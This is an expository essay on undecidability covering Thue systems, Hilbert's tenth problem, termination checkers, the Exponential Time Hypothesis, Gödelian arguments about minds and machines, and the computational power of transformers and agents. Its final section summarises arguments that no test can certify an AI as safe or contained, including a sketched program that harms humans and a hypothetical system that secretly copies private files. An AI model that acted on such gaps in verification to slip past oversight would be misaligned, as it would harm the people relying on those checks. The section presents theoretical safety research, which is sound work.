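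The reduction from the halting problem turns a machine's moves into replacements. Take a machine with one working state, a, that moves right along a row of 1s, prints another 1 on the first blank square and stops. Write its situation as a string between brackets, with the state just before the scanned symbol, as in the universal machine's records. The letter s marks a machine that has stopped. The list has four pairs:

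```
a1  ↔  1a       on a 1: move right and stay in state a
a]  ↔  s1]      on the blank at the end: print 1 and stop
s1  ↔  s        after stopping: remove a 1 on the right
1s  ↔  s        after stopping: remove a 1 on the left
```

If the machine starts with two 1s on its tape, the string changes as follows:

```
[a11]  →  [1a1]  →  [11a]  →  [11s1]  →  [11s]  →  [1s]  →  [s]
```

Every machine has a similar list of pairs. A line of the table that moves the machine's head left needs one pair for each symbol that may be to the left of the head. If the machine stops, its starting string can turn into [s], because the last kind of pair clears the tape.

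The converse takes more care because one may also use the pairs backwards, which might open a route to [s] that matches no run of the machine. If there is a route from the starting string to [s], consider the part up to where s first appears. The step that introduces s is a forward step. If any earlier step was backward, somewhere a backward step comes directly before a forward one. After the backward step, the machine has exactly one possible next move, so the forward step only undoes the backward one, and one can delete both. Repeating this leaves only forward steps, which form a run in which the machine stops.

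The starting string can therefore turn into [s] exactly if the machine stops, so a method for Thue's problem would solve the halting problem. With a universal machine, a single fixed list of pairs is enough.

Max Dehn had asked the same question about groups in 1911. In a group every letter has an inverse, and a letter next to its inverse disappears. This makes the encoding much harder, because one can insert a letter and its inverse anywhere, which can spoil the record of the machine's situation. In the 1950s Pyotr Novikov in Moscow and William Boone in the United States found separate ways around this. They added letters and rules that force any successful series of replacements to follow the machine's moves. Markov used related results in 1958 to prove that no method can always tell whether two four-dimensional shapes are topologically the same.

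### Hilbert's tenth problem

The tenth of the problems that Hilbert published in 1900 concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients for which one seeks whole-number solutions. He asked for a process that determines "in a finite number of operations whether the equation is solvable". Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and the Russian mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich found the answer. Their strategy, as Koymans and Pagano (2026) describe it in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, was to show that such equations can express every computation.

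A set of numbers is Diophantine if some equation with a parameter a has a solution exactly when a is in the set. The numbers from 0 upwards are one example, because Lagrange proved that they are exactly the sums of four squares, a = w² + x² + y² + z². Several equations can be combined into one, since A² + B² = 0 exactly when A = 0 and B = 0. To express that a program stops, an equation also has to describe a run of any length. By 1960 Davis, Putnam and Robinson could do this if unknowns were allowed as exponents, as in 2ⁿ. The remaining step was to show that ordinary polynomial equations can express 2ⁿ.

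Matiyasevich found the missing step in 1970, using the Fibonacci numbers. Later versions of his proof use Pell equations, such as x² − 3y² = 1. Its solutions in positive whole numbers form a series, in which y takes these values:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yₙ | 1 | 4 | 15 | 56 | 209 | 780 | 2,911 | 10,864 |

Each value is nearly four times the one before, so yₙ grows exponentially with n. An equation can easily express that y belongs to the series, but it must also involve the position n. Matiyasevich's key fact was that if yₘ² divides yₙ, then yₘ divides n. For example, y₂ is 4, and the first value divisible by 16 is y₈, whose position is a multiple of 4. Koymans and Pagano present this as an equivalence, but the converse is false, because 4 divides 4 and 16 does not divide y₄ = 56. The proof still works with the one-way statement.

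The Diophantine sets are exactly the computably enumerable ones. There is therefore a single equation with a parameter a that has a solution exactly when program number a stops, so no method solves Hilbert's tenth problem. It also follows that for every consistent formal system containing Robinson arithmetic, some equation has no solution, but the system cannot prove that it has none.

The reduction in the other direction is easy, because a program can try all combinations of whole numbers and stop when it finds a solution. Brossard wrote such a program, which stops at (1, 0, 0) for x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0 and runs forever for x² + 1 = 0.

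Brossard also used the tenth problem to prove Rice's theorem in a new way. The proof starts with one program that has the property P and one that lacks it. For any equation, we can write two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first behaves like the program with P and the second like the program without it. A method for deciding P would therefore give different answers about the two programs if the equation has a solution, and the same answer if it has none, because both would then run forever on every input. Comparing the answers would solve the tenth problem. The proof itself needs no self-reference and does not depend on whether *never* has P. It still relies indirectly on the diagonal argument, because the undecidability of the tenth problem comes from that of the halting problem.

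### From whole numbers to other number systems

A number field consists of the rational numbers, the roots of some polynomial, and everything one can calculate from them. For example, i, a root of x² + 1, gives the numbers a + bi with a and b rational. Each number field has its own integers, which in this example are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole.

The tenth problem is undecidable for such a system if some equation picks out the ordinary whole numbers inside it, because every ordinary Diophantine equation can then be translated into the system. Pell equations pick out the whole numbers in some number fields, but the rest required elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Bjorn Poonen showed in 2002 that it is enough to find an elliptic curve whose solutions in the rational numbers and in the larger field both come, up to finitely many, from a single solution.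 In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin proved that this method works for every number field if an unproved conjecture about elliptic curves is true.

Koymans and Pagano removed that assumption in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (December 2024). They built a family of curves that each have a solution by construction, then used a theorem about patterns among prime numbers to find one without too many other solutions. The tenth problem is therefore undecidable for the integers of every number field.

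The problem was harder still for the rational numbers. As late as February 2026, Koymans and Pagano wrote that there was not even a clear strategy for solving it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI proved that no method can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a rational solution. In November, Bhargava and Burungale (2026) proved a stronger result in *A Diophantine definition of $\mathbb{Z}$ in $\mathbb{Q}$*. They constructed an equation of degree at most four that has a rational solution whose first unknown equals q exactly when q is an integer.

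According to Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, Hilbert's tenth problem is already undecidable with 11 unknowns for whole-number solutions and with 38 for rational solutions. The corresponding question for all numbers in a number field, not only its integers, is still open in general. Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, answered it for fields generated by a single square root, assuming the abc conjecture, an unproved statement about prime factors.

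### Working within the limits

There are several ways to solve many cases of an undecidable problem, even though no single program solves them all.

One way to get a decidable problem is to restrict the class of questions. Hilbert's tenth problem is easy for equations with one unknown, because any whole-number solution other than 0 must divide the last nonzero coefficient. For x³ − 7x + 6 = 0, testing ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±6 gives the solutions 1, 2 and −3. Koymans and Pagano write that mathematicians widely believe the problem is also decidable for two unknowns.

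Presburger's method for whole numbers with addition covers much reasoning about counters and positions in a program's memory. Tarski's method decides every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. Like Presburger's, it removes quantifiers. For example, it turns "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" into b² − 4c ≥ 0. Since a point in the plane is a pair of real numbers, his method also decides the statements of elementary geometry.

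Another way is to let a program answer "don't know". Termination tools try to show that a program always stops, usually by finding a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and cannot go below 0. Compare these two loops on positive whole numbers:

```
while b > 0:   replace (a, b) with (b, remainder of a divided by b)

while n > 1:   if n is even, replace n with n/2
               otherwise, replace n with 3n + 1
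```

The first is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which stops because the remainder is always less than b, so b shrinks at each step. Nobody has found a similar shrinking quantity for the second, and whether it always stops is an open question called the Collatz problem.

The tools compete every year in the Competition on Software Verification. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that this year's contest ran 61 tools on 36,402 verification tasks for C programs. The scoring rewards caution. A correct answer earns one or two points and "unknown" earns none, but a false alarm loses 16 points and wrongly declaring a program correct loses 32.

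UAutomizer, developed mainly in Freiburg, came second in the termination category, behind PROTON, and first overall. On 8,218 tasks about whether a calculation can exceed the largest number the machine can store, UAutomizer scored 10,831 out of a possible 13,281, according to SV-COMP (2026). Infer, a bug finder built for quick warnings, scored −77,663 on the same tasks. Frohn (2026) reported in *termCOMP ’26* that at a separate contest in July 2026, the tool MnM found 131 new proofs that a list of one-way replacement rules, the kind Thue studied, can never run forever.

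Language models can also judge whether programs terminate. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave several models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 contest. They drew ten answers for each task and recorded "unknown" if the answers disagreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third, behind PROTON. But when the models correctly answered that a program can run forever, a checker accepted only about 41% of their proofs.

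One can also prove a particular program correct by hand and have a computer check the proof. In 2009 researchers in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, provided the hardware and a few other parts work as assumed. Such proofs are consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a method that works for all programs.

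Finally, one can write programs in a language in which every program stops. If the number of passes through each loop must be fixed before the loop starts, no program can run forever, and the programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Coq, the proof checker used for S(5), allows more functions, but it accepts a recursive definition only if it can verify that the recursion ends. Linux applies a similar rule to small programs that users load into its core. It refuses to run any program that its checker cannot confirm will end, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

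Such a language always leaves out some computable function, by the same diagonal argument that Hilbert and Bernays applied to the primitive recursive functions. In particular, no program written in the language can run all the others.

Nor does certain stopping make every other question decidable. For any program p and input x, consider this program, which always stops:

```
z(n):   run p on x for n steps
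        if it has stopped, give 1; otherwise give 0
```

For any program p and input x, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and gives 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program needs only fixed loops, meaning loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. It gives 0 for every n exactly if p never stops on x. Since no method can decide for every p and x whether p stops, no method can decide for every program with fixed loops whether it always gives 0.

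### Proved impossible, or only conjectured to be hard

Computer scientists also study problems that are decidable but seem to take too long to solve. An important example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of propositional formula can be true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause has three letters or negated letters joined by "or". A truth table always gives the answer, but with n letters it has 2ⁿ rows.

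In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is a fixed c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps. Nobody has proved it, but many other results assume it. For example, if the hypothesis is true, finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other takes exponential time in the number of points.

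OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The new method needs at most about 2 to the power n · log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

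There is no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 letters and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need new proofs.

Some limits on running time do not depend on a conjecture. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every decision method for Presburger arithmetic needs at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some sentences of length n, for a fixed c > 0. By contrast, the undecidability result for the integers of number fields rested on a conjecture from 2010 to 2024.

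No program can answer every halting question. The proof does not depend on any unproved hypothesis about how fast programs can be, and it applies to every program anyone could write, so advances in algorithms cannot change the result. For 3-SAT, by contrast, a faster method replaced a slower one that already gave every answer.

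## Do the theorems show that human minds exceed machines?

Gödel's theorem shows that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove some true sentence. People seem able to see that this sentence is true, so some have concluded that the human mind can do more mathematics than any machine. Turing rejected this argument. Gödel believed its conclusion, but by 1951 he thought the theorems proved only something weaker.

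### Turing on intuition and mistakes

In his thesis on ordinal logics, published in 1939, Turing distinguished the intuition mathematicians use to accept an axiom or rule of inference as valid from the ingenuity they use to choose the steps of a particular proof. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) quotes Turing's remark that before Gödel some people had hoped to replace all intuitive judgements with a finite number of rules. Given unlimited time, a machine needs no ingenuity, because it can search through all the proofs of a system. But no system proves every arithmetical truth, so mathematicians need intuition each time they adopt a stronger one.

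Turing did not conclude that machines are inferior. In February 1947 he spoke to the London Mathematical Society, in what Copeland calls the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He considered the objection that any machine for settling mathematical questions must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for a new method. He replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and that we forgive them but not the machine. He concluded that nobody can demand of one machine both that it never makes a mistake and that it is intelligent (*Alan M. Turing Quotes*, Today in Science History).

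The theorems limit only machines that never give a wrong answer. A program that may correct itself can do more, as this one does with the halting problem:

```
given p:   answer "never stops"
           run p
           if p stops, change the answer to "stops"
```

The program changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every p. This does not solve the halting problem, because while p is still running, nobody can tell whether the current answer is final.

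Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), calling it "the mathematical objection". For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, there is a question about another machine that M cannot answer correctly. Let Q be a machine that runs M on the question of whether Q will ever answer "yes", then does the opposite of what M predicts. As in the short proof for the halting problem, M must answer wrongly or not at all.

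Turing gave two replies. The first was that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. The second was that when we catch a machine out and feel superior, we have beaten only that machine, and other machines may be cleverer than we are. He thought there was "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines".

We may not always be able to beat even one machine. If M never answers the question about Q, the right answer is "no". But to know this, we have to know that M will never answer, which can be as hard as any halting question.

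### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel at first made a stronger claim than Turing would have accepted. According to Sieg, he told students at the University of Notre Dame in 1939 that no machine would ever replace the human mind, even for recognising which formulas of logic are valid. The undecidability of logic would show this only if people could always tell whether a formula is valid, which nobody has proved.

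Gödel was more careful in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, which Koellner (2018) analyses closely in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. He distinguished the arithmetical sentences that are true from those that people can prove by any argument they could recognise as conclusive. The set of sentences people can prove, K, is not tied to any formal system and includes whatever they could prove in principle, with unlimited time and no mistakes.

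Gödel observed that nobody can write down a formal system F and consistently claim both to see with certainty that its axioms and rules are correct and to know that they yield everything in K. Anyone who sees that F is correct also sees that it is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem F does not prove that. But he did not rule out that some F yields exactly K without our being able to recognise it as correct. In that case the following argument applies:

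1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the sentences in K.
2. Everything in K is true, so F proves only truths.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence A that F does not prove. So A is not in K.
4. The negation of A is false, so it is not in K either.
5. Therefore people can never prove or refute A, by any method.

So either no machine can produce exactly K, and the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole numbers. Both may be true. The solution of Hilbert's tenth problem implies that if a machine produces exactly K, some polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, but no human being could ever prove that it has none.

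Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", but it assumes that K contains only truths. If human reasoning were inconsistent even in principle, a machine could match it by proving every sentence, and no sentence would lack a proof. K must also describe idealized human reasoning, because actual people will only ever prove finitely many sentences, and a machine can print any finite list. The American logician George Boolos raised a more basic doubt, which Feferman (1995) endorses in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, that it is not obvious what it means for a mind to be a Turing machine, or how a machine would represent one.

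Logicians have since put the assumptions into a formal system. Koellner uses one that has the axioms of arithmetic, the standard principles of truth, and four axioms for K:

- K contains every valid formula of first-order logic.
- If K contains A → B and A, it contains B.
- Everything in K is true.
- If K contains A, it contains the statement that A is in K.

William Reinhardt, an American logician, proved Gödel's disjunction in this system in 1986. The axioms describe a very idealised mind, because it knows every valid formula and most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Anyone who accepts this notion of K should accept the disjunction.

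Gödel thought each alternative counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be just the working of the brain, which seems to have finitely many parts. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This second inference is weak, because programmers can create programs without knowing whether they will ever stop.

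Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. His hope rested partly on set theory, where mathematicians can add ever stronger axioms about infinite sets. Sieg reports that Gödel thought people might one day produce these axioms by a systematic but non-mechanical procedure, though he admitted that nobody had a well-defined one. Finding one would contradict Turing's claim, made without proof, that nobody can beat all machines at once.

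### Lucas's argument

The best-known attempt to prove what Gödel had only believed came from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. (He is not the Lucas who traced the history of the halting problem.) In a later retrospect, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he wrote the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article, to show that minds are not Turing machines. The argument has five steps:

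1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence, its Gödel sentence, that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. This holds for any machine, so minds are essentially different from machines.

Step 1 is safe if it concerns only the sentences a machine produces, because the sentences any program lists are the axioms of some formal system. Step 2 is Gödel's theorem. The trouble is in step 3, as the American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. We can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can prove that too, as the proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows.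 To go further than the system, we have to know that it is consistent.

It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. Koellner gives the example of arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, arithmetic can refute it by checking a counterexample, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Knowing whether the system is consistent therefore requires settling the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could do in 2018.

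In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). We now know that Koellner's system is consistent, but we learned this from a long proof, not by reflecting on the system. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unsettled, can replace the Riemann hypothesis in the example.

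The proof is also an example of ingenuity in Turing's sense, and it shows how much a search within a formal system can achieve. Lucas's argument concerns sentences that a given system cannot prove, so a machine's success within one system neither supports nor refutes it.

Lucas might reply that an ideal mind could in principle recognise whether any given system is consistent. But a program that searches for a contradiction in a system runs forever exactly if the system is consistent, and Koellner points out that judging every system correctly would amount to having an oracle for whether such programs run forever. No machine can do that, so assuming that an ideal mind can do it already assumes that minds exceed machines.

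Lucas also presented the argument as a contest, in which a mechanist proposes a particular machine and assures him that it is consistent. Lucas can then rely on this assurance to assert the machine's Gödel sentence. But the machine could also prove the sentence if it were given the assurance as a new axiom.

### A machine that cannot identify itself

In 1967 the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew attention to a possibility that Gödel had already allowed for. We may be machines that cannot find out which machines we are. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later tested three versions of this idea against the axioms for K:

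| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly K | Yes (Reinhardt, 1985) |
| We can know that some machine produces exactly K | Yes (Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that we can know produces exactly K | No (Reinhardt, 1985) |

The last claim fails because, as Gödel argued, if it were true we would know that the machine was consistent, which the machine itself could not prove.

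The other two claims are weaker than they may look. Someone can know that one ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. In the same way, an ideal mathematician could know that some machine matches K without being able to prove which. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had refuted only the claim that we can identify our own machine. The results show that no argument from these axioms alone can prove that we are not machines, but they do not show that we are. Koellner finds no further assumption in Lucas's argument that would help.

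### Penrose's first argument

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose offered a reason for thinking that we could recognise our own system as sound. He put it forward in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His argument is about the methods that mathematicians share, and not about the brain of any one person:

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following an algorithm, and let F be the corresponding formal system.
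2. Mathematicians accept only steps that they can see to be valid, so they could see that F is sound.
3. They could therefore see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. F does not prove this sentence, so F does not capture their methods.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts that mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. But he rejects step 2, because the algorithm might be as complex as a simulation of the whole brain. Craig's method would turn it into a formal system with axioms and rules, but those rules might be just as complex, and nobody could tell by examining them whether they were valid. Mathematicians can still be careful, because each line of a proof can be simple enough to check even if nobody can survey the brain process that produced it.

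Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he did not think Penrose's argument made it more so. He found several technical errors in the argument. For example, Penrose had treated the statement that a system is ω-consistent as if it had the simple form "program p never stops". Penrose (1996) accepted these corrections, and both men agreed that the errors did not affect the main argument.

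Feferman's more important objection concerned how we know that a system is consistent. Penrose held that we understand what its axioms are about and see that they are true. But logicians can also prove a system consistent by using another that they have more reason to trust, as Gentzen did for arithmetic. Feferman showed that most everyday mathematics needs only fairly weak systems. Knowing from such proofs that particular systems are consistent gives us no reason to think that we could recognise the soundness of a system as complex as a brain.

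### Penrose's replies

In reply to the suggestion that mathematicians may be fallible machines, Penrose granted that they make mistakes, but said that these can be corrected and measured against an ideal standard of proof. He asked how a merely computational being could come near a standard that is not computable. The self-correcting program for the halting problem does so, because it eventually settles on the right answer for every program, although no program can compute those answers without mistakes. So mathematicians' striving towards a non-computable standard is not evidence that their minds are non-computable.

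He also argued that an unknowable algorithm for mathematics could hardly have evolved, because our ancestors gained nothing from an ability to settle questions beyond the reach of set theory. He thought natural selection could only have favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability must be non-computational. It is plausible that selection favoured a general ability, but the claim that it must be non-computational assumes that no computational process can have a general ability to learn, which the theorems do not show.

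Penrose added that if engineers built a mathematical robot, they would know the procedures that produced it, so its algorithm could not be unknowable. Current AI helps to test this premise. Engineers know how they train a language model, but they cannot infer from this that everything it asserts about mathematics is true, so they use proof checkers such as Lean. Penrose also wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could ever hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation like the one in his book. Language models now do so, but this prediction was separate from his logical argument, which still needs its own answer.

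### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complained that almost all his critics had overlooked the main argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. It does not require us to examine a system and see that it is sound. In it, "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of proof that people could use":

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Since I am supposing that this is true, F′ is sound too.
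3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F. F′ contains my methods and this assumption, so F′ ought to be able to derive it too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones, because it does not require anyone to find out which system they are. But he blamed the contradiction on a different premise, that we know our own methods are sound. To show this, he used an argument from Daryl McCullough that adapts a result of Löb's.

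Let B(A) mean that a reasoner firmly believes A, and suppose that B has the three properties that Löb required of provability. Let G be a sentence for which the reasoner accepts G ↔ ¬B(G). The proof of the second incompleteness theorem then works with B in place of Prov. If the reasoner also believes in its own consistency, it continues as follows:

```
1.  ¬B(0 = 1) → G       as in the second incompleteness theorem
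2.  ¬B(0 = 1)           the reasoner believes in its own consistency
3.  G                   from 1 and 2
4.  B(G)                from 3, since the reasoner knows what it believes
5.  ¬B(G)               from 3, since G ↔ ¬B(G)
```

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a machine, so the same contradiction would arise for a non-mechanical mind that satisfied these conditions. Chalmers concluded that even if our reasoning is sound, we cannot know this with complete certainty.

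Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if a reasoner may make claims about anything. He described a reasoner that asserts all the true sentences of the form "program p never stops" and nothing else. No program can list exactly those sentences, so this reasoner is not a program. It can privately trust its own assertions without contradiction, because G is a claim about the reasoner and so is not one of the sentences it deals with.

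The example shows that self-trust is not always contradictory. However, Penrose's second argument uses the premises "I am F" and "my methods are sound", and neither has the form "program p never stops". He limited the conclusions that a reasoner may assert, but the argument still requires trust in reasoning that contains these wider claims.

Later formal work points to the same difficulty. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner found that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply even to sentences containing the words "true" and "provable". Unrestricted notions easily produce paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true". He constructed a system, DTK, that handles such notions, and proved Gödel's disjunction in it. Johannes Stern's *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can formalise Penrose's argument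 in a straightforward way. Stern found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy proves that no machine matches the mind, but he finds the proof unconvincing because it depends on a pathological feature of that theory.

In conversations that Hao Wang recorded, Gödel said that clearing up these paradoxes would yield "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Logicians now have several consistent ways of treating the paradoxes, but nobody has used any of them to produce a convincing proof.

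## What do the theorems say about AI systems?

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, and a language model on its own has a small, fixed amount. Systems built around these models can store files and run programs, so the theorems may apply to the whole system even if they do not apply to the model.

### Is a language model a Turing machine?

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the transformer again. The transformer can read only a fixed number of tokens, its context window, and it calculates with a fixed number of digits. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) therefore treats a deployed model as a fixed function from the tokens in its window to probabilities for the next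 token.

Suppose that the system always picks the most probable token. Each window then leads to exactly one next token. Here is a toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of two, which drops its older token at each step:

| Window | Next token | New window |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 01 |
| 01 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 00 |

Starting from 00, it writes 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 and so on forever. Any model of this size must stop or return to an earlier window within four steps, so trying all the windows answers every question about it. A model with 100,000 tokens and a window of a million has 10 to the power 5,000,000 possible windows. Questions about it are still decidable, but there are too many windows to try them all.

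When a text is too long for the window, the system needs a rule for choosing what the model reads. Cui and colleagues show that this rule largely determines what the system can compute:

| Rule for long texts | Working memory |
|---|---|
| Replace older text with a short summary | Fixed, however long the input is |
| At each step, remove one token from the front of the text and add the new one at the end | As long as the input |
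| Use unlimited storage or run programs | Unlimited |

The second rule resembles one of Post's normal systems, except that the text never grows. On any given input, such a system must therefore eventually stop or repeat itself. But no method can tell, for every such system, whether it answers "yes" to at least one input. For any program p, we can design a system that answers "yes" exactly when its input is a complete record of a run in which p stops. The system can check the record without using more space than the record takes up. Some input gets a "yes" exactly when p stops, so a method that could always tell would solve the halting problem.

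Many papers nevertheless prove that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute every computable function. Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the most influential proof in 2021. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), their transformer imitates a Turing machine by producing one output per move, which records the state, the printed symbol and the direction. There is no tape. To find the symbol on the scanned square, the model adds up the earlier moves to get the square's position, then looks for the last time the machine was there. For the two-state busy beaver, whose six moves appear earlier, it has to find the following:

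| Move | Position of the scanned square | Last earlier move made there | Symbol on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | move 1, which printed 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | none | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | none | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | move 4, which printed 1 | 1 |

The proof assumes that the model can look back at every earlier output, so the model's context window must grow with the length of the run. The proof also marks step i with numbers such as 1/i, so the model's numerical precision must grow too. In a common 16-bit format, 1/3000 and 1/3001 round to the same number. Cui and colleagues conclude that proofs of this kind describe a family of ever larger models and do not show that any single model is Turing-complete.

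*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer of fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. Each additional 1 in a sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 changes its value, but beyond some length the model can no longer distinguish the sums. Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem, because the effect of changing one token on the model's output shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the text's length. Replacing a 1 with a 2 changes the sum, but in a long enough sum it hardly changes the output, so the model cannot keep preferring the right answer by any fixed margin.

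Qiao and colleagues also prove that agents, meaning transformers that work in a loop with a memory and simple tools, are Turing-complete. The extra power comes from the unlimited memory. Cui and colleagues note that a system able to run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever transformer it uses. Real agents have large but finite storage, so the theorems apply to them much as they apply to laptops. Neither is exactly a Turing machine, but a method for analysing agents that worked for every amount of storage would have to solve the halting problem.

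### The argument that no test can certify an AI as safe

Several authors have used this to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider the problem of telling whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm humans. For any Turing machine T and input I, they describe this program:

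```
HaltHarm(T, I):   run T on I
                  harm humans
```

Suppose a program runs a Turing machine T on input I in isolation, which hurts nobody, and then harms humans. The program harms humans exactly if T stops on I, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem. Applying this to a superintelligent machine requires assuming that the machine can simulate every Turing machine and that its input may contain any program.

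Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a more general argument. He defines an alignment property as a set P of partial computable functions, and a program has the property if the function it computes is in P. He assumes that some computable functions are in P and others are not. Rice's theorem then implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is aligned. His proof is the usual reduction from the halting problem. It builds a program that behaves like a known aligned program if a given machine halts, and otherwise never answers, which he counts as misaligned. If alignment means only "never does harm", a program that never answers is aligned, so the proof uses a known misaligned program instead.

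The definition makes some strong assumptions. Whether a program is aligned depends only on which output it gives for each input. A program that secretly copies private files before it answers is therefore as aligned as one that gives the same answers without copying them, unless the copying counts as output. The definition also allows no degrees of alignment and requires that someone has already drawn an exact line between good and bad behaviour. All inputs matter equally, including those nobody will ever enter.

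Gumbau Mezquita argues against the idea that, because real hardware is finite, we can avoid Rice's theorem by checking every case. The argument uses a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which states that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite domain. This is surprising because a program can list the first-order sentences that are true in every domain, finite or infinite, by searching through proofs.

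The proof adapts Turing's description of a machine in first-order logic. For each machine M, one writes a sentence that describes the start, the effect of each line of M's table and the fact that M eventually stops. If M stops, the sentence is true in a finite domain with enough moments and squares for the whole run. If M never stops, the sentence is false in every finite domain, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite domains would therefore also list the machines that never stop, which is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita's sketch omits the necessary clause that the machine is in only one state at a time. Without it, one could make the sentence true for any M by declaring the machine to be in all its states at once.

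Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no method can decide, for every safety requirement, whether it holds on hardware of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check a requirement on any single finite system, but points out that the search may take impossibly long.

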